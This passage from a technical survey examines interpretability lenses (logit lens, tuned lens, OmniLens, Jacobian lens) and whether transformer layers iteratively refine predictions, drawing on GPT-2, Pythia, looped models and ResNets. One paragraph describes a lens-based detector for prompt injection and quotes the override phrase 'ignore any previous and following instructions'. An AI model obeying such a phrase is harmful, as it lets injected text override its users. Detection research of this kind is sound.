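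Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so translators trained on the original model could stop working. Belrose and colleagues tested this with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. They combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own unembedding and compared the result with translators trained on Vicuna.

There was no significant difference on a dataset of conversations. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, the copied translators increased the KL divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so the worst case is more than a bit per token, which isn't negligible. The copied translators still did substantially better than the logit lens.

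Fine-tuning seems to have left the format of the hidden states mostly intact, at least the part the lens uses. Researchers can therefore train translators once on a base model and apply them to models fine-tuned from it, or use them to watch for changes during fine-tuning. But this evidence comes from one pair of models from 2023, and heavier training after the base model could change the format more.

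### A simpler map that predicts the hidden state

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, had much the same idea at the same time. They also learn a matrix for each layer, but they ask it to predict a later hidden state instead of the output distribution. For a hidden state h(l) and a target layer m, they choose the matrix A that minimises the sum of

‖ A h(l) − h(m) ‖²

over a set of examples. This is ordinary linear regression. It needs no gradient descent through the unembedding and much less computing. For the largest GPT-2, they used only 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia, with one random position from each.

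Squared error penalises a mistake in any entry of the hidden state, including entries that barely affect the output, while KL divergence penalises only mistakes that change the output probabilities. The tuned lens should therefore match the output better, but both groups left the direct comparison to future work.

Yom Din and colleagues compared their method with using the intermediate hidden state unchanged, which for GPT-2 is the logit lens. They measured how often each method's top token matched the model's final top token. In the early layers of GPT-2, their method matched 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44 of 48, its match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than the logit lens's. The logit lens therefore missed a good deal even in the GPT-2 family, where it worked best.

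The difference was larger in BERT, which fills in a masked word instead of predicting the next one. In its first ten layers, the top token from the unchanged hidden states was almost never among the model's ten most likely tokens. With the learned matrices, the top token matched between 8% and 52% of the time, depending on the layer and on how many of the model's most likely tokens counted as a match. A person also judged whether the top five tokens from each layer were grammatically plausible in 50 sentences. They found 85.4% of the tokens from the learned matrices plausible, compared with 52.8% from the unchanged states.

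The matrices also work on other kinds of text. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted them on Wikipedia and tested them on news, agreement with GPT-2's final top token fell by 8% on average, and in the other direction it fell by 5.5%. The drops should have been larger if the matrices had only captured patterns specific to their training text.

Yom Din and colleagues then replaced single parts of GPT-2's layers with linear approximations and let the rest run normally. Replacing attention did the least damage, even though attention is the only part that moves information between positions and its linear replacement can't do that. They speculate that a position often collects most of what it needs from the context in the early layers. If they are right, later hidden states would be easier to predict from earlier ones at the same position, which would help explain why a single matrix can skip so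 many layers.

### Translators for larger and newer models

The size of a translator's matrix grows with the square of the hidden state's length, so the original method takes a lot of computing resources for large models. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* that the largest model with trained lenses before their work had 20 billion parameters. Full matrices for the 126 layers of Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B would contain 33.8 billion numbers.

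Their alternative, OmniLens, restricts the matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction:

A = I + (α/r) B C

Here C reduces the hidden state to r numbers, B expands them back to full length, and α is a fixed scale. With r = 64, the translators for the 405-billion-parameter model shrink to 266 million numbers, though Pettyjohn and colleagues trained them for only eight steps, to show that the process works. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) had already compressed the regression method in a similar way, passing the hidden state through a bottleneck 1% of its length.

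On the smallest GPT-2, whose hidden state has 768 entries, translators that could respond to only 64 directions had a mean KL divergence of 0.600 from the model's output, compared with 0.543 for full matrices. These results are close, which supports a moderate version of the shared-format claim for GPT-2, since the restricted matrices leave the other 704 directions unchanged.

But the full matrices don't look like an identity with a small correction. The best rank-64 approximation to what the full matrix learned kept only 59% of its squared size, and this truncation raised the KL divergence at the last layer by 54%. A translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full one. So quite different matrices can give almost equally good readings, because they only need to agree on hidden states that the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. A trained matrix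 therefore doesn't identify a unique code that the layer uses.

A tuned lens's top token at an early layer also depends partly on how the lens is built. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a rank-64 translator and a full translator to imitate the same output, but at the earliest layer the two translators' top tokens matched only 56.7% of the time.

The training loss also takes a lot of memory, because the lens must score the whole vocabulary at every position. On the smallest GPT-2, scoring only the model's 512 most likely tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.8 GB, but it raised the KL divergence in the first four layers from 1.019 to 1.631. This reduced loss ignores any probability the lens gives to other tokens. Adding a random sample of those tokens, weighted to correct for the sampling, brought the divergence back down to 1.062 while using 8.2 GB.

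Pettyjohn and colleagues used this version to train 482 lenses on LLaMA-3.3-70B, covering the outputs of attention and the MLPs as well as the residual stream. They then repeated an application from the original tuned lens paper, in which a detector is trained on the prediction trajectories of normal prompts and flags prompts containing an injected instruction such as "ignore any previous and following instructions". The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random attacked prompt above a random normal one. On two sets of science questions, the detector scored 0.80 and 0.67 with the trained lenses, and 0.68 and 0.56 with the logit lens.

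In the original experiment, on Pythia-12B, detection with the tuned lens was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks and usually better than with the logit lens. But it was not clearly better than a simpler detector that used the hidden state of one middle layer, so detection doesn't depend on reading the hidden states as predictions.

Other recent work has mostly reused the 2023 method. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) trains translators on text in Indian languages instead of English. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) kept all the original settings for three models that answer questions about images, including Qwen3-VL-8B. The probability of "yes" swung considerably in the early and middle layers before it settled. They had trained the lenses on ordinary text, so some of the swings may come from hidden states unlike those the translators were trained on.

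In a separate test, *LatentLens* trained translators directly on the hidden states at image positions. These translators improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of language model and image encoder but did worse for the other three. This may be because there is usually no next word to predict in the middle of an image, so the model's final output there may be a poor target for training them.

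### When the translator does the model's work

A translator is trained to match the model's final output, so nothing in training limits it to the prediction a layer has reached. In the rotated toy model, the translator that only undid the rotation gave "Paris" a probability of 0.59 after layer 2. Suppose that layer 3 rotates the state back and then always turns (x, y) into (2x − ⅔y, 2y − ⅔x). The state (1.5, 0.75) becomes (2.5, 0.5), and the model gives "Paris" a final probability of 0.87, as before.

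That calculation is linear, so a matrix can do it too. A translator that undoes the rotation and also performs layer 3's calculation gives "Paris" 0.87 after layer 2, with a KL divergence of zero. Training would produce this translator rather than the one that gives 0.59. The prediction trajectory would then be flat from layer 2 onwards, and someone looking at it would conclude that layer 3 does nothing.

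A translator can approximate only part of what the later layers do, because real layers aren't linear and a translator can't bring in information from other positions. But the regression results suggest that this part is substantial in GPT-2. When a tuned lens gives "trumpet" at layer 12, the hidden state there contains enough information to favour "trumpet". The lens doesn't show whether the model has already turned that information into a prediction, will do so at layer 20, or reaches "trumpet" in some other way.

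If "prediction" means available information, a hidden state already contains a prediction when an affine map can extract the answer from it. Iterative inference is a stronger claim, that layers improve a guess that later layers build on. Being able to extract the answer doesn't establish this, because the information could remain in the hidden state for ten layers before any layer uses it.

The difference matters most when a model has to work something out in stages. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, might first retrieve "France" and then use it to get "Paris". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a finding by the developers of the Jacobian lens, a method based on how small changes to a hidden state affect the output. On such prompts, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step. Barez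 and colleagues, citing the same work, add that the tuned lens does this more than the logit lens, and conclude that it is better suited to studying what a model is likely to predict than what it is computing.

In a more practical example, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used each lens to choose the layer for steering. It trained its own tuned-lens translators on 100 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, they made geography answers much easier to read at layer 22, raising the score from 0.260 to 0.698. Yet using the tuned lens led to the best steering layer for only one of five kinds of task. For analogies, it led to layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24, the best layer and the one chosen using the logit lens. Faulty training is unlikely to explain these results, because on Pythia the paper's translators closely matched the results of EleutherAI's released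 ones.

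## Would any deep network show the same improvement from layer to layer?

In GPT-style models, the tuned lens generally predicts better at each successive layer. A strong objection to treating this as evidence of a running prediction is that probes should get more accurate with depth in any model, because each layer uses the previous layer's features to compute more useful ones. Blaine raised this objection on LessWrong, in the comments on Blaine's post *gradient descent in activation space a tale of two papers*, which is about whether GPT models learn from the examples in a prompt by running a kind of gradient descent on their hidden states. Blaine was replying to a commenter who asked whether the two lenses weren't already some evidence that the models update a prediction iteratively.

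Blaine's example was Inception, an image classifier whose early layers respond to lines and gradients. Later layers respond to curves, then circles, then eyes, then faces. Faces are much more useful than lines for working out what a picture shows, so a tuned lens trained on this network should also have lower perplexity at later layers. But we have no reason to describe the line detectors as an early guess that later layers revise. To be convinced, Blaine wanted a single lens that works at every layer, which would show that the prediction keeps the same format as the layers update it.

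### The same curve in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had already run almost the same experiment that Blaine describes. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to predict the image's class, without letting the classifiers affect the network. Inception v3 has no residual connections, so its layers don't add to a running sum, yet the fall in error with depth was almost perfectly steady. In ResNet-50, which has residual connections, the error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last of 16 blocks, rising only once, by one percentage point.

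A layer can't contain more information about the class than the layer it was computed from (the data processing inequality), but it can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they match. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right. If the next layer adds the product of the two entries as a third entry, a linear classifier can get all four right. Accuracy rises from 75% to 100%, even though the first layer contained no prediction for the second to revise.

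In a language model, attention is another reason for lens readings to improve from layer to layer. The inequality applies to all the positions together, but a lens reads one position at a time, and attention brings in information from the others. At the last word of "Miles Davis plays the", the hidden state starts out as little more than the vector for "the". No lens could find "trumpet" there until attention had added information about Miles Davis. The readings would therefore improve as this information was added, even if the model worked out its prediction only in the last few layers.

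The pattern doesn't depend on attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV, two kinds of language model that pass information between positions through a recurrent state. Perplexity fell at every layer in these models too. This extends the convergence claim to more models, but makes the perplexity curve less useful for telling one kind of computation from another.

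Some improvement occurs even without training. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network with random weights, using images of handwritten digits, and the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Digits are easy to recognise, though, and random layers may help less on harder tasks. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) reports that training layers one at a time without labels did not make the classes easier to separate linearly, but fine-tuning with labels quickly did. Much of the improvement in trained networks therefore probably comes from training them on the task, but this would be true whether a network builds features or revises a guess.

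### How early and how smoothly?

The logit lens must match the model's output after the last layer, so only the way its predictions change before then can be evidence of a running prediction. Smooth improvement from layer to layer is weak evidence, because the curve for Inception v3 was also smooth, and that network has no running sum.

Early convergence looks more promising. In ResNet-50, the first eight of the 16 blocks accounted for only about a third of the total fall in error. In GPT-2, the model's eventual top token was usually among the top few candidates by the middle layers. But these measures aren't equivalent, because Alain and Bengio counted a probe as wrong unless its first choice was the true class, while the GPT-2 test used the model's own final choice as the target and allowed it to rank second or third. Many next tokens, such as "of" in a familiar phrase, are also easy to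 predict, so a feature-building network might find them early too. A fair comparison would train the image probes to match the classifier's own output and score both networks the same way.

### Moving a translator to another layer

Blaine pointed to an experiment that comes closer to the single lens. Belrose and colleagues took each translator they had trained on Pythia-12B and applied it to the hidden states of every other layer. They define the transfer penalty from layer l to layer m as the resulting increase in cross-entropy loss:

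penalty(l → m) = loss of translator l on layer m − loss of translator l on layer l

The penalties were low overall and tended to grow with the distance between layers. Blaine called this suggestive but not compelling. The other commenter thought that lenses would transfer much worse between the layers of an image model, but admitted to not knowing. The commenter also suggested that transfer might work in GPT models because residual connections carry most of the information forward unchanged.

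That suggestion weakens the evidence. Suppose the translator for layer 10 gives "trumpet" a probability of 30%, and layers 11 to 14 write only in directions that don't affect this translator's output. Applied at layer 14, the translator will still give "trumpet" 30%, so it transfers perfectly even though none of those layers has updated the prediction.

We can separate persistence from updating by looking at the sign of the penalty. If the prediction merely persists, the layer-10 translator should have the same loss on layer 14 as on layer 10, and the penalty should be zero. If the later layers improve the prediction in a format that this translator can read, its loss should fall, and the penalty should be negative. Belrose and colleagues summarise the usual result for nearby layers as a modest increase. On the definition above, that suggests that the old prediction mostly survives, but that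 the old translator doesn't capture the improvement. (If they instead subtracted the loss of layer 14's own translator, which their wording doesn't quite rule out, a small penalty would leave room for improvement.)

Pairs of layers with more similar covariance matrices also tended to have lower penalties (Spearman correlation −0.78). Covariance describes the whole hidden state, not only the prediction, so we would expect this if transfer worked because most of the state stays the same. One way to check is to train a probe for something that no layer needs to revise, such as the part of speech of the current word. If that probe transferred between layers just as easily, we could infer little about predictions in particular from successful transfer.

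The penalties were higher when a translator was trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions (layer 5 and later) and tested on a layer without them than in the reverse case. Belrose and colleagues connect this asymmetry to the outliers, and a translator that had learned to compensate for a large entry could well go wrong when the entry is missing. But hidden states at earlier layers also contain less information about the next token. That alone would raise the loss, so differences in format may explain only part of the asymmetry.

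### The logit lens is already one lens

One reply to Blaine is that the logit lens already uses the same lens for every layer, and on GPT-2 its readings get closer to the model's final output in later layers. The final classifier of an Inception network can't be applied to every layer in this way, because the early layers' outputs are the wrong size.

The persistence of content from layer to layer can't on its own explain why GPT-2's readings improve, because a fixed lens would give the same reading of unchanged content each time. The constant that makes GPT-2's readings favour common tokens can't explain the improvement by itself either, because it is the same at every layer.

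However, simple addition could produce the same improvement. Suppose the final logits are the sum of 48 unrelated contributions of equal size, one from each layer, and no layer responds to what the earlier ones wrote. The running sum would have a correlation with the final sum of about 0.5 after 12 layers, 0.71 after 24 and 0.87 after 36. A fixed lens would show steady convergence, and in a sense each layer would improve the total, but no layer would be revising an earlier guess. Testing whether later layers respond to the existing prediction would require changing that prediction and seeing whether their contributions change.

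The reply also fails for other model families. On GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens gives nonsense or repeats the input at many layers, so the layers can't all share the unembedding's format. The middle layers might still share a different format, which only the last layers convert to the unembedding's. If so, a single trained translator would work on all the middle layers of GPT-Neo, even though the logit lens doesn't.

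### How much of the reading comes from the translator?

Some of a trained lens's accuracy may come from its translator. After the first layer, the hidden state still identifies the current token fairly well, and a translator could learn that "the" often follows "of". The lens's output would then look like an early prediction, even if the model had not yet made one.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They call the gap between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*, and they measured it on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model.

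| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probe with a hidden layer was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so using an affine map doesn't prevent memorisation.

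Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. The first layer probably made it easier to identify the word, and so to memorise a tag for it. A curve of tuned-lens perplexity by layer has the same weakness as probe accuracy, because it reflects both what the model has computed and how easily a translator can look up an answer at each layer.

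*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but criticises these control tasks. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. A model that memorises the most frequent tag for each word will therefore do best on the control, so the control may be too easy and too unlike language to be a fair comparison.

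Belrose and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang as a reason to train translators on the model's own output, but a translator trained this way can still memorise word pairs. The model's output, like real text, gives "the" a high probability after "of", so learning to look up such pairs still lowers the translator's loss.

A simple control could be a translator trained on the hidden state before the first layer. That state contains nothing about the earlier words, so the translator can predict the next token only from the current one (and perhaps its position). Its loss shows how well lookup alone can predict the next token, and later readings can be judged by how much they improve on it. Two controls in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead confirm that the code works. An untrained identity translator reproduces the logit lens, and a reading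 at full depth reproduces the model's own output. The paper also warns that its lens readings measure how accessible a prediction is and don't identify which layers compute it.

### Three controls that would help

One control would be an untrained GPT. Its output is useless as a prediction, so the translators would have to learn from actual next tokens. The improvement across its random layers would show how much of the usual improvement comes from mixing information together and training a translator on the result. The closest experiment so far uses handwritten digits, which is a very different task from predicting text.

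Another test would be to train a tuned lens on a language model without residual connections. If the curve were the same, it couldn't depend on a running sum. Inception v3, which has no residual connections, already shows this for image classes. The test may be difficult for language, because very deep networks are hard to train without skip connections. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network that they expected not to train under normal conditions. It trained once they added a connection that bypassed the first half, but their probes showed that the first half then did nothing useful.

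The control closest to Blaine's request is one translator trained on the hidden states of all layers at once. If it did nearly as well as separate translators, and its readings also improved with depth, that would be good evidence for a shared format. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) proposed testing whether neighbouring layers can share a lens, mainly to save computing resources, but left the test for later work. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few directions from a learned dictionary, on every layer of a model. One version first passed each layer through its own tuned-lens translator to make the formats more similar. That version doesn't settle the question, because this control has to avoid using a separate translator for each layer. The published work on the lenses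 doesn't seem to include a test of one translator trained on all layers.

### Models that repeat the same block

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) explains that this gives a model more computation without more stored weights. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers, while Huginn repeats a core of four layers and runs the two layers before it and the two after it only once. These models are a useful test for the lenses because, by design, each pass applies the same weights.

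In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the logit lens to Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, and to Huginn with 16 repetitions. They compared both with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Over eight prompts, they measured how often the lens's top token matched the token the model produced next.

| Where they applied the logit lens | Top token matched |
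|---|---|
| Ouro, in the middle of a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro, at the end of a loop | 64–71% |
| Huginn, throughout the repeated core | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the final layer | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8 to 40 | at most 9% |

Ouro's readings do converge if we look only at the end of each loop. On ordinary text, the KL divergence from the final output was 1.7 nats after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. But one layer before the end of the fourth loop, it was 0.8 nats. Ouro's developers trained the model to predict the next token at the end of every loop, and the lens works well at those points. Huginn's developers varied the number of repetitions during training, so its output layers had to work with states from many depths. Wang and Reid think this explains why the lens works a little at every depth in Huginn. The match rate doesn't rise across the repetitions,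 however, so readings can stay flat even in a model built to iterate.

These results suggest that the logit lens is a poor test of iteration. It can fail in the middle of a loop that the model certainly repeats, and it can succeed because of where the developers applied the training loss.

Looped models also suggest that Blaine's condition is too strict. Wang and Reid fitted a Jacobian lens, which maps a hidden state to a later layer using the model's average response to small changes. When every lens mapped to the final output of Ouro, a looped model, the matrices for adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.989, compared with 0.804 for layers 48 apart and 0.087 for layers 190 apart. Matrices for the same layer in two different loops were no more alike than other pairs. From these numbers alone, we might conclude that Ouro was an ordinary deep network whose format drifts with depth.

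The repetition appeared when each lens was aimed at the end of its own loop. Matching layers in different loops then had an average similarity of 0.885. In Huginn, lenses at the same distance from their targets had a similarity of 0.9991, and one lens could replace the other. The target matters because a lens aimed at the final output, as the tuned lens is, has to make up for all the remaining computation, and an early layer has more of it left than a late one. So the translators for layers 10 and 14 may differ even if both layers use the same format, and a single translator for both layers could fail on a model that does refine a prediction.

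Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found that Huginn's readings depend heavily on both the layer and the lens. They gave it 100 arithmetic questions and tracked the rank of its eventual answer with the logit lens and with the coda lens, which first passes the hidden state through Huginn's two final layers. The ranks swung up and down with every repetition of the core instead of converging smoothly. After the core's fourth and last layer, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for the same hidden state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". But Wang and Reid found that the logit lens did best after the last layer. They used chat prompts instead of arithmetic, which may explain the disagreement.

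When Lu and colleagues looked only at the layer where each lens worked best, the answer's rank improved quickly in the first few repetitions. Comparing the same layer across repetitions could therefore show convergence, even though reading every layer in order shows oscillation.

A model that reuses the same weights in every loop doesn't necessarily run the same algorithm each time. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained small looped models to follow an eight-step path through a graph and applied the final readout after each loop. The models could reach the same destination through different sequences of readings, and the algorithm could differ between loops within one model. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives several examples where extra loops move the prediction towards the correct token, and one where they move it away from a token that was already correct.

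A stable reading can also come from a model that keeps working out the answer again, as Huginn does, rather than storing it or refining a guess. For the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Wang and Reid could read "Tokyo" from the second or third repetition onwards. But Huginn receives its encoded input again at every repetition. When they removed that input from the eighth repetition on, the median rank of the answer went from 11 to 2,749 in a single step, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they replaced the input with another prompt's, the model gave the other prompt's answer in all 30 trials, even when they made the switch after three quarters of the repetitions. An ordinary GPT doesn't receive its input again at each layer, although its later layers can use attention to return to earlier words.

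In other models, the logit lens can still read out an intermediate result after that result has stopped affecting the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer GPT-2-style model that produces six "latent thoughts", which are vectors instead of words, before it answers. On a two-step arithmetic problem, the logit lens gave the correct intermediate result an average probability of 36% to 71% at all six thoughts. They then changed one of the input numbers and restored the original hidden state at one thought at a time. Restoring the first thought recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy, and restoring the second recovered about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring later thoughts recovered none, even though the intermediate result was still readable there.

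## Does each layer move the prediction towards lower loss?

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether each layer lowers the loss in image classifiers by comparing the layer's update with the gradient of the loss. They argued that training should push the update to point against the gradient, which is the direction that lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues repeated the comparison on a language model and found that the updates aligned with that direction very consistently but only weakly.

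### Why training favours downhill updates

Let loss(h) be the loss we would get by applying the model's final classifier directly to a hidden state h. In a GPT-style model, this is the cross-entropy loss of the logit lens. Let g(l) be the gradient of this loss at h(l). If the next layer's update is small, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of the update and the gradient:

loss(h(l+1)) ≈ loss(h(l)) + F(h(l)) · g(l)

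This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the slope of the loss as constant over the whole step. Repeating it for every later layer gives

loss(h(L)) ≈ loss(h(l)) + F(h(l)) · g(l) + … + F(h(L−1)) · g(L−1)

Training lowers the left-hand side, the loss of the model's actual output. It can do this by making the dot products on the right negative, which means the updates point at least partly against the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore compare a layer to a step of gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, except that the layer changes the hidden state instead of the weights.

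The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update's size, so it is accurate only for small updates. It also applies to the sum over layers, so one layer can raise the loss if later layers lower it by more. *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* (Wang, Wei and Li, 2026) makes this point about residual networks in general. Ordinary training applies no loss to the middle layers, so a layer may move the hidden state away from the target if that makes a later correction easier.

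### A downhill step in the toy model

In the toy model, the hidden state after layer 2 is (1.5, 0.75), and the lens gives "Paris" 0.59, "London" 0.13 and "the" 0.28. If the actual next token is "Paris", the gradient is the average of the three tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by these probabilities, minus the vector for "Paris". This is (1.46, 0.54) − (2, 0) = (−0.54, 0.54).

Layer 3 adds (1, −0.25). The dot product of this update with the gradient is −0.68 and the cosine is −0.86, so the update points mostly downhill. The first-order formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.68 nats, but it falls by only 0.385, from 0.528 to 0.143. The formula overestimates the fall because the slope flattens as "Paris" becomes more probable, and the update is large, at 61% of the length of the hidden state. If the layer added only a tenth of this update, the loss would fall by 0.064 nats, close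 to the predicted 0.068.

A long update can raise the loss even when it points in exactly the opposite direction to the gradient. If the actual next token is "the", the gradient is (0.46, −0.46). An update of (−1, 1) has a cosine of −1 with the gradient, but it overshoots, making "London" the most likely token and raising the loss from 1.28 to 1.56 nats.

The test applies the final classifier to a middle layer, so, like the logit lens, it assumes that the middle layer already uses the output format. In the version of the toy model where every hidden state carries an extra (0, 3) until the last layer removes it, the update at layer 3 is (1, −3.25). This update has a cosine of −0.88 with the gradient, and the loss falls by 4.47 nats instead of 0.385. Nearly all of that fall comes from removing the extra (0, 3), which is the same for every text. A layer that only converts the hidden state into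 the output format can therefore look like one that greatly improves the prediction. The test can also miss an improvement that a layer makes in a format the unembedding can't decode.

### The ResNet experiments

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each residual block in these networks adds its output to its input, as a layer in a GPT does. The deepest network, ResNet-110, had 54 blocks in three stages. The average cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block in all four networks, on both training and validation images. In the deeper networks, it was more strongly negative in the higher blocks. For the last block of ResNet-110, it was around −0.1.

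In three of the four networks, the hidden states change shape between stages, so the final classifier fits only the last stage. When Jastrzębski and colleagues attached it after each block in that stage, the cosines were still negative, and accuracy rose very gradually. For the earlier stages, they presumably calculated the gradient of the final loss by working backwards through the later blocks. That gradient shows which change to the hidden state would lower the loss after the later blocks have run, which may differ from the change that would improve a prediction made immediately.

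They also measured the size of each update relative to the hidden state it was added to. In two of the networks, the first few blocks made large updates, up to twice the length of the hidden state, and the later blocks made much smaller ones. Removing the first block from either network ruined accuracy, while removing most of the later blocks made little difference. They conclude that the lower blocks mainly learn new representations and the higher blocks refine them.

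The split was much weaker in ResNet-110 and in the fourth network, a wide ResNet. Both have extra layers between stages that transform the whole hidden state instead of adding to it, and Jastrzębski and colleagues think these layers do most of the representation learning. A GPT has no such layers, so we might expect its first layer to make an unusually large change. *Deja Vu* (2023), a study of how to run language models with less computation, found such a change in Meta's OPT models. After the first layer, the updates were much smaller than the hidden states. Their small size is encouraging for the first-order formula, because the final normalisation makes an update's size relative to the hidden state matter more than its absolute size.

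The late blocks of ResNet-110 mostly changed predictions for borderline images, which Jastrzębski and colleagues define as those that a change of less than 10% in probability would move into or out of the correct class. Over the last five blocks, the next block often corrected a large share of these images, while accuracy on the whole dataset barely changed. We would expect this from small refinements. But the last block increased the average loss on test images, even though it reduced the loss on training images.

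### Can refining blocks share their weights?

If the higher blocks all perform the same kind of refinement, one block should be able to replace several. Jastrzębski and colleagues first took the last block of the trained ResNet-110 and ran it 20 more times, scaling down its output to stop the hidden state from exploding. The cosines then stayed negative at every extra step, and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. There were only 51 such images on average, so the gain was about five images. The test loss got worse again.

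Sharing weights between blocks made the network harder to train. In one version of ResNet-110, all the blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage used the same weights, which cut the number of parameters to about a third. This version fitted the training images less well than the ordinary ResNet-110. It did about as well in training as a 38-layer network with a similar number of parameters, but worse on validation images. Applying the same block repeatedly made the hidden states, and then the gradients, explode at the start of training.

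Batch normalisation caused most of the trouble. It rescales a block's internal values using their mean and variance over a batch of images, and these statistics change with each repetition of the block. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore gave each repetition its own statistics and its own learned scale and shift. They also started the scale at a low value.

| Network | Parameters | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
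|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, separate weights | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, shared weights with the fix | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 110 layers, separate weights | 1.7 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

With the fix, repeating blocks helped a little on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Separate weights helped more on both. The higher blocks may therefore do similar work, but they don't seem to be interchangeable copies of one refinement step. (The comparison isn't clean, since a network with three times as many parameters has other advantages.)

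Looped language models have since made weight sharing work on a larger scale. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ouro's developers made its 48-layer block by duplicating a trained 24-layer model, and each half goes through the same stages of processing as an ordinary Llama model. Ouro's shared weights therefore repeat a whole sequence of different operations rather than one small step towards lower loss.

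### The same test on Pythia

Belrose and colleagues ran the cosine test on Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer model, using about 16 million tokens of text held out from training. At every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05.

In pairwise comparisons of 250 random vectors, the 5th percentile of the cosines was −0.0006. Nearly all the cosines in Pythia were below that, so random directions would almost never produce this alignment.

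However, Belrose and colleagues joined the updates for all 2,048 positions in a sequence into one vector of 8,388,608 numbers and did the same with the gradients, so the figure of 95% describes whole sequences, not individual positions. If the cosine at individual positions averaged −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 46% of positions would have a positive cosine, meaning that their updates point towards higher loss. But if the positions varied independently and counted equally, the cosine for a whole sequence would have a standard deviation of only 0.002 and would almost always be negative.

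The number of entries in the vectors also explains why the random cosines were so small. At a single position, where the vectors have only 4,096 entries, the 5th percentile of random cosines would be about −0.026, so a cosine of −0.03 would hardly be remarkable.

Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, because real updates and gradients tend to favour certain directions. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured cosines between the updates of neighbouring layers. Against random vectors, a cosine of −0.1 was six standard deviations from zero. When they instead drew vectors independently from each layer's real updates, a typical case of the effect they were studying was only about three standard deviations from zero. A similar control for Pythia would compare each update with the gradient from a different text.

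### What can a cosine of −0.05 show?

Squaring the cosine gives the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient. The largest cosine in Pythia has a magnitude of 0.05, which gives a share of 0.25%. The other 99.75% lies in directions that, to first order, don't change the loss of an immediate guess. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a layer does little except improve that guess. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes iterative inference and the view that components perform specialised jobs as "non-competing" hypotheses. The Pythia result fits that description well, because most of each update could be doing other work.

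However, the cosine can be small even if the model is refining its prediction, because the gradient depends on the actual next token, which the model has no access to. In the toy model, the final output gives "the" a probability of 0.12. If that is accurate, "the" will be the next word 12% of the time, and layer 3's update will then have a cosine of +0.86 with the gradient. Even a model that refined its prediction perfectly would therefore sometimes move towards higher loss. Averaged over the three possible tokens, the dot product of the update and the gradient in the toy model is still negative, at −0.49.

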